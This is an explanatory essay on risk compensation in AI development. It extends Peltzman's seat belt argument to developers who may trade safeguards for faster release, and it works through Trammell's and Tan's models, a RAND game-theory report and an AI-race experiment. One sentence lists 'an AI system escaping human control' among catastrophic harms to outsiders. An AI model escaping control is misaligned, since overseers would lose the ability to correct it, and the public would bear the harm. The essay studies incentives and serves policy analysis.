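# Risk compensation when AI harms fall mainly on third parties

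## What risk compensation is and why it matters who is hurt

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk in response to a safety improvement. The standard example is a driver who puts on a seat belt and then drives a little faster because a crash is now less likely to kill them. The driver gives up part of the belt's protection in exchange for shorter journeys, while pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, face more danger from the faster car. In a 2000 lecture to a world conference on injury prevention, James Hedlund said the general hypothesis is that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions.

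The same reasoning can apply to AI developers, because they also choose how fast to go. A developer can release a model sooner, to more people, with greater capabilities or with more freedom to act unsupervised. "Faster release" here covers all of these. Faster release brings the developer revenue and market share, while many of the possible harms fall on people who never bought anything from it. If developers respond to better safeguards by releasing faster, the public could get less protection than the safeguards were designed to provide, or even be in more danger than before.

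### Peltzman's driver

The idea is older than seat belt laws. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before (recounted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*).

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, developed the idea of risk compensation into a full economic argument in 1975. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government had required several safety features in cars. According to the economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib in 2023, these included belts for everyone in the car, a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a windshield that was harder to penetrate and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Engineers estimated the benefit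 of such devices by assuming that people would drive the new cars exactly as they had driven the old ones, an assumption Peltzman dropped.

LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* works through Peltzman's reasoning as a textbook problem. A driver wants to arrive soon, and may enjoy speed for its own sake, but also wants to stay alive. Peltzman called the speed and thrills "driving intensity" and treated them as something a driver gets by accepting a higher probability of death. Without a seat belt, the driver speeds up until another mile per hour is no longer worth the extra chance of dying. A belt makes any given crash less likely to kill the driver, so each extra mile per hour adds less to the risk of death. The driver then goes faster until the gain and the risk balance again. Crashes become more frequent, though the driver survives more of them.

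Peltzman's driver is fully rational and understands the danger, and Henderson points out that the faster trip is a real benefit to the driver. Henderson also describes taking more care when a passenger was less protected. When his young daughter needed to unbuckle on a highway to fetch a book from the back, he slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely.

A seat belt does nothing to protect a pedestrian, whose danger depends on how often cars hit people and how fast the cars are going. The driver may care about pedestrians, and the law gives some further reason to, but the driver feels that risk less directly than the risk of going through the windshield. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) summarized engineering studies as implying that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without compulsory safety devices. Peltzman concluded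 that offsetting effects had cancelled virtually all of that benefit. His data over time suggested that the devices had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. A companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), argued that regulation had probably lowered the real cost of an accident by more than the market would have, and that drivers had responded to the lower price.

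Later researchers disputed the size of the response far more than its existence. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that the devices' engineering benefit appeared to be much larger than the response. Peltzman did not mean his argument as advice against seat belts, and he called that reading "ridiculous" in a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*.

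### How much of the gain disappears

The argument so far implies that drivers will take more risk when they wear a seat belt, but not how much more. A driver who compensates need not end up in more danger than before the belt. Vrolix stresses that the claim is only that the driver loses some of the added safety.

In a small model from LibreTexts, drivers' preferences determine how much of a safety improvement goes into more intense driving. The chance of an accident is *x*, driving intensity is *y*, and the car's safety technology is *S*. These are related by *y* = *Sx*, so better technology allows more intensity at the same chance of an accident. If the driver's satisfaction is (1 − *x*)*y*, substituting for *y* gives *Sx*(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 1/2 whatever the value of *S*. When *S* doubles from 1 to 2, a driver who kept intensity at 0.5 would see the chance of an accident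 fall from 50 to 25 percent. The driver in the model doubles intensity instead, and the chance stays at 50 percent. (The figures are unrealistically high so that the model's graphs are easy to read.) This result depends on the formula chosen for satisfaction, and a driver with different preferences would keep some of the safety gain.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger prediction that, in the long run, people offset virtually all of any safety gain unless the level of risk they aim for changes. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they perceive with this target level and adjust their behaviour until the two match. The theory remains much more controversial than the claim that drivers adapt to some extent.

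The offset is the share of a safety improvement's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, shows how to measure it by comparing the gain that engineers expect if nobody changes behaviour with the gain that follows. If only half of the expected gain occurs, the offset is one half.

In an imaginary region, 100 drivers and 20 pedestrians die on the roads each year. Seat belts would save 20 of those drivers if everyone kept driving the same way.

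| | Driver deaths | Pedestrian deaths | All deaths | Offset, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before belts | 100 | 20 | 120 | |
| Belts, same driving | 80 | 20 | 100 | None |
| Belts, slightly faster driving | 85 | 25 | 110 | Partial (one half) |
| Belts, faster driving | 88 | 32 | 120 | Complete |
| Belts, much faster driving | 90 | 36 | 126 | More than complete (130 percent) |

Drivers are safer with belts in every one of these cases, including the last, where total deaths rose. Someone who counted only drivers would put the offset in the last row at one half and call the belts a success. The size of an offset therefore depends on whose injuries are counted, and a decision-maker that looks only at its own losses can be right that it is safer while people overall are worse off.

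All of these outcomes are possible in principle. *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) notes that Peltzman had shown that total deaths could rise. Evans found real cases of several of these outcomes. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than those without, but still kept a larger margin against skidding, so the extra speed offset only part of the safety gain. In a five-year comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, cars struck about twice as many people at the painted ones, relative to the number who used them.

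### Whom a safeguard protects

A seat belt is a self-protecting safeguard, meaning one that lowers the decision-maker's own expected loss. A softer front bumper is a third-party safeguard. It reduces the injury to a pedestrian whom the car hits and does almost nothing for the person at the wheel. (A third party is someone who suffers harm from an activity but neither runs it nor buys from those who do.)

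AI developers use both kinds. A filter that stops a customer-service chatbot from giving embarrassing answers protects the developer's sales and reputation. A safeguard that stops a model from helping a novice make a biological weapon mainly protects people who may never have heard of the company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025. They did so because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

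A seat belt makes speeding less dangerous for the driver, which gives the driver a reason to go faster. A softer bumper protects pedestrians instead, so it gives the driver a reason to go faster only to the extent that concern for pedestrians or fear of a court was already slowing the driver down. Similarly, a weapons safeguard changes an AI developer's calculation only to the extent that the developer counted an attack as a loss to itself.

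Many safety measures protect both the people who decide how much risk to take and third parties. Good brakes protect the driver and pedestrians, and a weapons safeguard may also spare the AI developer a lawsuit or a ban. The technology alone doesn't show whom a safeguard protects, since software that screens a model's inputs and outputs can block either an insult to a customer or a recipe for a toxin. It is more useful to classify safeguards by how much of the loss they prevent would have fallen on the company that decides when to release the model.

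### Costs that land on someone else

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. When a driver goes faster, the added danger to pedestrians is an externality. The internalized share is the fraction of the loss to society that the decision-maker treats as its own. If an accident would cost society $10 billion and a company acts as though it would lose $500 million, its internalized share is 5 percent. Legal damages, lost customers, and concern for the victims can all raise that share.

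Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. Once they have lost that, a larger disaster costs them nothing more.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for the harm. Writers often use the term interchangeably with risk compensation, and the two can lead to the same behaviour, but they have different causes. A seat belt can lead to risk compensation because it makes the driver's injury less likely, while insurance can create moral hazard because someone else pays for the damage. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, treats risk compensation as a related but separate concept. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, object to loose use of the term "moral hazard" in debates over solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They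 argue that often no higher authority is shielding anyone from the consequences, and that the term is then a misnomer for direct risk compensation.

A developer that releases sooner because its new filter prevents harmful mistakes is showing risk compensation. The same developer could also show moral hazard, which does not require a safety improvement, by skimping on testing because its owners cannot lose more than their shares.

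### AI harms that fall on outsiders

Some AI failures mainly hurt customers. A company that buys access to an unreliable model gets bad work, complains and may take its business elsewhere. Other harms fall on people who took no part in the sale. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, because the cost of developing the product doesn't reflect all the harm it does to society. Their example is a system that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery, which causes psychological and social harm to the people depicted, who may not be customers of anyone involved.

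Catastrophic harms to outsiders would be large, sudden and probably rare. Examples include an attack with a biological or chemical weapon that an AI system helped to make, a severe cyberattack, and an AI system escaping human control. The developer and its staff might be among the victims, but they would be a tiny part of the total, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

Diffuse harms are spread thinly over many people or arrive slowly. Scams, blackmail and manipulation using AI-generated content mostly fit this description, as do labour market disruption and a gradual loss of people's autonomy. A single case can devastate its victim without noticeably affecting the developer's finances. Bengio and colleagues observe that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. AI harms are hard to trace because responsibility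 is divided among those who develop a model, build applications on it, deploy them and use them.

So the responsible party may pay for only a small share of the harm, whether the harm is catastrophic or diffuse. After a catastrophe, victims might know exactly whom to sue but find that the defendant can't fully compensate them. When the harm is diffuse, the responsible party may have enough money, but few victims can show who owes them compensation.

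Competition also pushes developers to move faster. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, so the private reward for speed can be large even where the social benefit is small.

Developers still give some weight to harms they will not have to pay for. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks tend to concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, whose victims would mostly be outsiders, and give less attention to intimate imagery. Fear of regulation, fear of a ruinous scandal, or sincere concern could explain this pattern. Whatever the reason, it is a mistake to set the internalized share of harm at zero merely because the victims are strangers.

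### Three answers about AI developers

Some people expect AI developers to respond to better safeguards by releasing systems faster, leaving the public to bear the added danger. Peltzman argued that drivers did much the same when cars became safer, by driving more riskily and endangering pedestrians.

Others argue that a safeguard won't lead a developer to take more risks if it reduces only harms the developer ignores. A company that never slowed down to protect outsiders has no reason to speed up once they are better protected, so outsiders keep the full benefit of the safeguard. On this view, the problem is that the company gains little by building the safeguard.

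A more optimistic view is that markets already restrain developers, because business customers will pay for safer models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a formal version of this argument. In its analysis, competition among the firms that buy access to a model generally raises the provider's investment in safety, but catastrophic risks are left out. Outsiders may also benefit from faster release, for instance through better medical care or scientific research, and those benefits should be weighed against any danger the extra speed brings them.

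## The view that developers spend safety gains on faster release and the public pays

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) expresses in simple mathematical form the view that developers respond to better safeguards by releasing models faster. A possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they prefer. This training makes AI more reliable, other things equal, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models.

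In Trammell's model, safety work can leave the world in more danger even though the lab is neither careless nor misinformed and has no rivals.

### One lab choosing how far to go

The lab deploys a single AI system, which either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or turns out to be safe. (An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.) The lab chooses *C*, which stands for how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it. Before the lab chooses, people outside it have done an amount *S* of safety work. The probability that the world survives is

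*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Survival is certain if the lab deploys nothing, and it becomes less likely as *C* rises. More safety work slows that decline. At *C* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 raises survival from 61 to 78 percent, which is the gain an engineer would expect.

In Trammell's model, a catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab and survival is worth *C* + *k*. Capability, *C*, is measured by its value to the lab, so each extra unit adds one unit of satisfaction. The number *k* is how much better the people at the lab consider life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab chooses the *C* that maximizes *P*(*C* + *k*), where *P* is the probability of survival.

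A little more capability raises *C* + *k* at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers *P* at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The lab keeps going while the gain is larger than the loss and stops when they are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. (Setting the derivative of exp(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*) to zero gives the same answer.) So when *S* is greater than *k*,

*C*\* = *S* − *k*

*P*\* = exp(−*C*\*/*S*) = exp(−1 + *k*/*S*)

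When *S* is no greater than *k*, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using. The lab deploys nothing and survival is certain.

Most people would put *k* above zero, since they would rather live without AI than die because of it. In that case, more safety work makes *k*/*S* smaller, and the chance of survival falls from 100 percent toward exp(−1), or about 37 percent. If *k* = 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the lab raises capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 47 percent. It would have risen to 78 percent if the lab had kept capability at 1, so the added capability offsets nearly 180 percent of the safety gain.

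The lab overshoots because *k* is fixed. Doubling *S* halves the proportional loss of survival from each further unit of capability, and the lab responds by doubling *C* + *k*. Since *k* doesn't change, *C* must more than double. Survival depends on the ratio of capability to safety work, so it falls.

Trammell compares a lab trading off capability against survival to a shopper dividing a budget between carrots and potatoes. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots become cheaper and the shopper probably buys at least as many as before. The shopper might use the savings to buy more potatoes, but might also buy fewer or the same number. In the model, safety work lets the lab give up less survival for each unit of capability, so it works like a subsidy for capability.

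Aeroplanes show that this can happen in practice. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying worthwhile, which led to more accidents. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, which the formula above does not predict.

### How much depends on the assumptions

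The size of the offset depends heavily on *k*. If the people at the lab think life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is zero and the offset is complete, so survival is 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. Survival improves with safety work only if they think life without AI is worse than a catastrophe. Even then, at *k* = −1, the same doubling of safety work raises survival only from 22 to 29 percent, and the lab's response cancels about three-quarters of the expected gain.

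The exponential formula matters less, because the same results hold for any formula in which extra safety work lets the lab scale up capability by a fixed proportion without changing the risk. The lab also doesn't have to judge the danger correctly. If it always overestimates the amount of safety work done by a factor of two, it deploys too much and survival is lower throughout, but more safety work still reduces survival when *k* is positive. Other mistakes can make the offset larger or smaller. For example, a lab that overrates one safeguard will respond too strongly to it.

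Timing matters more. If the lab commits to a level of capability before outsiders add safety work, it cannot respond, and the public gets the full benefit. Trammell thinks real life lies between this case and the one in the model. A safeguard that arrives a week before a launch may change little about that launch, but the lab can account for it when planning its next AI system. The model also leaves out the lab's own safety work. A lab that could count on outsiders might do less of this work, which would add to the loss from risk compensation.

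Trammell does not know whether the effect is large for AI, and offers the model as a way to think about when it would be. The results are especially extreme because the model assumes that the value of capability to the lab grows without limit. If the gains run out at some point, the lab eventually has no reason to respond to further safety improvements by adding capability.

### Adding the people outside the lab

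Trammell's model does not separate the lab's losses from everyone else's. The extension that follows is not Trammell's. Suppose that a catastrophe costs outsiders an amount *D*, and that the lab's internalized share of this loss is *a*. The lab's expected payoff becomes

*P*(*C* + *k*) − (1 − *P*)*aD* = *P*(*C* + *k* + *aD*) − *aD*

The last term is the same whatever the lab does, so it does not affect its choice. The lab behaves as it did before, with *k* + *aD* in place of *k*. In the following table, *k* is 0 and *D* is 100.

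| Share of outsiders' loss the lab counts | Capability when *S* = 2 | Survival when *S* = 2 | Capability when *S* = 4 | Survival when *S* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 37% | 4 | 37% |
| 1% | 1 | 61% | 3 | 47% |
| 2% | 0 | 100% | 2 | 61% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The lab that ignores outsiders is the most dangerous at both levels of safety work, but it doesn't respond worst to an improvement. Its offset is complete, so survival doesn't change. The lab that counts 1 percent makes things worse, because it had been holding back more and had more caution to give up. The lab that counts 2 percent goes from releasing nothing to running a 39 percent risk of catastrophe. A smaller internalized share therefore means more danger but a smaller offset, so someone who looked only for labs that sped up after a safety improvement could overlook the most dangerous one.

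In the 1 percent case, when safety work doubles, the lab's own expected gain from AI (*P* times *C*) rises from 0.61 to 1.42, and the expected loss to outsiders rises from 39 to 53. If the lab ignores outsiders entirely, its expected gain doubles from 0.74 to 1.47 and outsiders' expected loss stays at 63, so the lab takes the whole benefit of safety work that other people did. These figures exclude anything outsiders might gain from the technology.

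A lab that counted the whole external loss would release nothing until *S* passed 100. Beyond that point, survival would also fall as safety work increased, reaching 61 percent at *S* = 200. This fall would not show that the lab was exploiting anyone, because the lab would be weighing the full loss against the gain. In this model, a lab exploits the public when it counts only a small part of the loss in its decision.

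Even the lab in the top row has some reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would destroy its own gains from *C*. This is its only reason for restraint, and safety work weakens it. The calculation does not apply to harms that would not affect the developer's profits.

### A loss that every racer shares

A lab with no competitors releases nothing if it cares enough about a catastrophe, but competition can remove that restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two rival nations racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all kinds of work. The argument could also apply to companies.

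Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it turns out to be safe. The racer who comes second gets a share *f* of the value. If the system is unsafe, each racer suffers a loss *R*, whichever of them deployed it. (Some of these letters differ from Tan's, to avoid confusion with the model above.) The expected payoffs are

Deploying first: (1 − *f*)π*V* − (1 − π)*R* − *I*

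Coming second: *f*π*V* − (1 − π)*R*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*R*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a racer compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*f*)π), a threshold that does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, that there is an even chance of a safe outcome, that the winner takes everything and that each racer would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is better than letting a rival do so once AGI is worth more than 20. At a value of 50, a racer expects to lose 35 by deploying first, but 50 if its rival does, so it deploys. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only above a value of 120. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If each racer would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the upper threshold rises to 1,020 and the lower one stays at 20. A worse catastrophe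 therefore widens the range in which rivals race against their own interests. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, which many people hope would serve as a warning, would not slow the race unless it also changed the payoffs.

The formula also bears on risk compensation, because a safety improvement raises π, the chance of a safe outcome, which lowers the value at which going first is worthwhile. In the example, raising π from 50 to 80 percent lowers that threshold from 20 to 12.5.

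How much of the safety gain this cancels depends on how the prize changes over time. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on research before deployment, τ, according to π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which researchers learn to make the system safe. The following calculation uses these formulas but goes beyond Tan's own results. If the prize is fixed at 50 and the cost is 10, going first becomes worthwhile once π reaches 20 percent. That takes 2.2 years if λ is 0.1 a year, and 1.1 years if researchers learn twice as fast. The system is equally unsafe on both dates, so the racers have turned all of the safety gain into an earlier release. If the prize is growing, it is smaller on the earlier date, so the racers need a higher π to make deployment worthwhile, and some of the safety gain remains.

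Better safeguards at only one racer create a different pressure. A racer that believes its system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, because doing so would prevent the rival's more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as *R* multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities. In the example above, a racer that puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 45 percent will deploy at a value of 10, half the usual threshold. The size of the potential catastrophe now affects the decision, but a larger one makes the racer deploy sooner. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, each of whom has presented their company as a safer or better guide to the technology than its competitors.

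### When the loss does not cancel

The cancellation requires the loss to be the same whoever deploys. This is plausible for human extinction, but much less plausible for a cyberattack or biological attack that a particular company's model helped someone carry out. That company could face lawsuits, a ban and the loss of its customers, some of whom might move to its rival. These consequences appear only in the payoff from deploying first, so they raise the threshold, which is why Tan proposes making the racer who deploys liable.

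Concern for the victims does not make a developer hold back if a rival would harm them just as much. A conscientious lab in the extended version of Trammell's model holds back because doing so prevents the harm, but in Tan's race the same lab expects the harm to happen anyway. A developer could therefore have a high internalized share and still behave as if it had none.

The hypothetical social planner in Tan's paper counts only the two racers' losses, so in the paper's example the planner would wait until AGI was worth 220. Including the losses of the rest of humanity would make that figure much higher but leave the racers' own threshold at 20.

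Tan's other main assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the second racer gets a quarter of the value, the threshold in the example doubles from 20 to 40, and if it gets two-fifths, the threshold rises to 100. With an equal split, going first has no advantage at any value. Sharing the value still leaves the catastrophe out of the formula, but it removes much of the reason to hurry. AI companies now sell similar models, and one that releases a few months late can still find customers. The assumption of a single winner therefore fits them poorly. It is a forecast that a future system would give its owner lasting dominance.

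### Whether a rival would wait

A racer in Tan's model compares going first with coming second. Somebody deploys either way, so the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. It would not cancel if the racer could compare deploying with both sides waiting. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider this possibility and reach a different conclusion.

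Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, the expected damage from a riskier AGI. The table shows one country's expected payoff in an example with *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25.

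| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whatever the value of *c*. This is Tan's cancellation. If the rival keeps to baseline, a country that accelerates gains 20 but loses *c*, because the danger exists only if that country creates it. When *c* is below 20, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 20, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration. In general, the threshold is *c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

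Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas countries already in a race take each other's acceleration for granted. Mathematically, the reply is fair, because the best response to a rival who is certain to accelerate is the same in both models. The disagreement is over whether that certainty is justified. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, which would let each side see whether the other was keeping to a slower pace. In their repeated version of the game, restraint is easier to sustain if slower development brings better returns along the way and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

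Several other authors reject the idea that a race is inevitable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, in which states that want to survive do better to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

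A philosophy teacher's online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to be stable. Let *W* be the value of winning, *L* the harm from losing control of the AI, and *q* the probability of losing control. If a rival has paused, building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qL*. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable once *q* exceeds 10 percent. The essay does not address whether anyone could negotiate or monitor such a pause.

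These arguments for restraint depend on the racers being among the victims. In the table, *c* is the loss that a racer itself expects. If an accelerated race would do 1,000 units of expected damage, mostly to outsiders, a country that counted 3 percent of it would set *c* at 30 and could settle into mutual restraint, while one that counted 1 percent would set *c* at 10 and accelerate. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country able to push more of the risk onto others might choose differently. A company whose worst accidents would mostly hurt strangers is in that position, so the optimistic result is weakest for harms to outsiders.

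The number of competitors matters too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are few firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff. Above a critical number of firms, the expected payoff is negative, but they still race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. As Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), they may as well compete and hope to win. This is consistent with Tan's view of crowded races. But giving each firm more resources has opposite effects above and below the critical number. With few enough firms, it can lower the risk of catastrophe because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

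Cheaper computing power has similarly mixed effects in an earlier model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. When the developers are identical, a lower price makes a disaster more likely only if performance improves faster than safety as spending grows. In the paper's formula, safety work becomes harder as systems become more capable, and the result depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. So a developer that becomes able to go faster will not necessarily become more dangerous, even in a race.

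### People playing at an AI race

All of these results assume that players are rational. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play for money in a simple version of the race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each participant took the role of a company competing for technological supremacy.

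In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

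Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30 percent risk.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent. But participants chose Unsafe about equally often, 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group and 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose it 64.0 percent of the time. Their appetite for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

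The difference between the 60 percent and 10 percent groups resembles a safety improvement, since the same reckless choice is less dangerous in the second group. People responded to the lower risk by choosing Unsafe more often. A rough calculation from the group averages puts the average risk from Unsafe choices, before allowing for who won, at 33.5 percent in the 60 percent group and 6.4 percent in the 10 percent group. If behaviour had been the same in both groups, the second figure would have been 5.6 percent. The change in behaviour therefore offset about 3 percent of the expected reduction in risk, far less than the complete or more than complete offset in Trammell's model.

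That small figure is weak evidence against the model, however. The game allowed only two speeds, and even if everyone in the 10 percent group had chosen Unsafe in every round, the offset would have been only 16 percent. Participants could not respond to greater safety by building something far more powerful. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers collected the 10 percent group's data later, and about two-thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60 percent group.

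The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it, after allowing for several other factors. The payoffs gave participants some reason to copy. Against someone who always chose Unsafe, a player in the 90 percent group could expect to earn about 5.4 units by staying Safe and losing, and about 6.8 by matching the rival and tying. The gain from matching was larger in groups with a lower maximum risk.

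The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who trailed were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who trailed were less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

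The setback in this game hit only a player who had won or tied, unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model. The experiment shows people risking their own earnings to keep up with a competitor, but they could not put anyone else at risk.

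## The view that a harm the developer ignores leaves nothing to offset

The players in that experiment could lose only their own winnings, so any change in the danger gave them a reason to play differently. But many AI safeguards reduce losses to other people. A developer that ignores those losses has no reason to release faster when a safeguard reduces them.

*Notes on risk compensation* repeats a famous thought experiment about drivers that helps show why. Suppose a government banned seat belts and fitted every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Everyone would drive more carefully. Now suppose it mounted the spike on the front bumper instead, pointing at pedestrians. Drivers who cared about pedestrians or feared prison would still slow down. A driver with neither motive would drive the same way with or without the spike, so pedestrians would get the whole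 benefit of removing it.

Hedlund, as Vrolix reports, turned this into a rule of thumb that road users will not compensate for a measure that does not affect them. To compensate, they must also notice the measure, have something to gain by changing their behaviour and be free to change it. AI developers usually meet these other conditions because they know which safeguards they have installed, earn money from faster release and mostly choose their own release dates. So whether they compensate for a safeguard that protects third parties depends mainly on whether the harm it prevents already mattered to them.

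If the developer ignores the harm, the public's complaint is about the level of risk. The developer is less dangerous with the safeguard, but still dangerous. It also has no selfish reason to build the safeguard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

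### Whether developers are holding back

The argument applies only to harms that would not affect the developer. It does not cover the existential catastrophe in Trammell's model, which would harm the lab too, so even a lab that ignored outsiders would offset safety work.

A reader challenged that result too, in the discussion beneath the essay, arguing that the strongest effects require "meaningful restraint", meaning that people are achieving far less than they could because they worry about safety. The reader did not think this was happening and thought it might never happen, with the world going at nearly full speed until AI brought triumph or disaster. In that case nobody would have any caution to give up, and safety work would simply help.

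Trammell, who claimed no expertise on AI, largely agreed about the present. When Trammell wrote in 2024, AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not holding developers back much. Trammell saw a good chance that this would change. Developers might one day be able to build a system that would bring about a utopia if it worked but carried a large risk of catastrophe. They would then be more likely to stop well short of what they could build, and each safety improvement would let them go further.

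Trammell uses heroin to show why this gap matters. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so much more dangerous. It currently kills fewer people than alcohol does. If someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular and eventually kill more people than alcohol does now. Passenger aircraft are at the other extreme. Flying them as recklessly as possible would save only a few minutes and a little money, so pilots and airlines have little to gain from taking more risks when safety improves.

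Elvik, a traffic researcher whose work Vrolix summarizes, similarly concluded that people are more likely to respond to the removal of a road danger if they had already adapted to it. When engineers widen a narrow road, drivers who had slowed down for it will speed up, but those who never slowed down have no lost speed to regain.

Trammell's description of AI systems in 2024 now seems out of date, because several companies added weapons safeguards in 2025. If those companies would have delayed or restricted their models without the safeguards, they were showing restraint, and the safeguards let them give some of it up. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats "capability restraint" as a separate factor in developing AI safely, alongside progress on safety and evaluation of the risks. Trammell worries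 that progress on safety could reduce restraint.

The reader's second reply concerned a future in which everyone does hold back. The main danger then might come from the developer who was most optimistic about the risks and pressed ahead alone. Much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, so it could reduce that danger even if it also made the average developer bolder. Trammell welcomed the suggestion and compared such research to evaluations, which help a developer learn how dangerous a model is without making it any safer. The reply is convincing for research that uncovers problems, but less so for a working filter, which reduces the risk without revealing much about it.

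### A limit on capability

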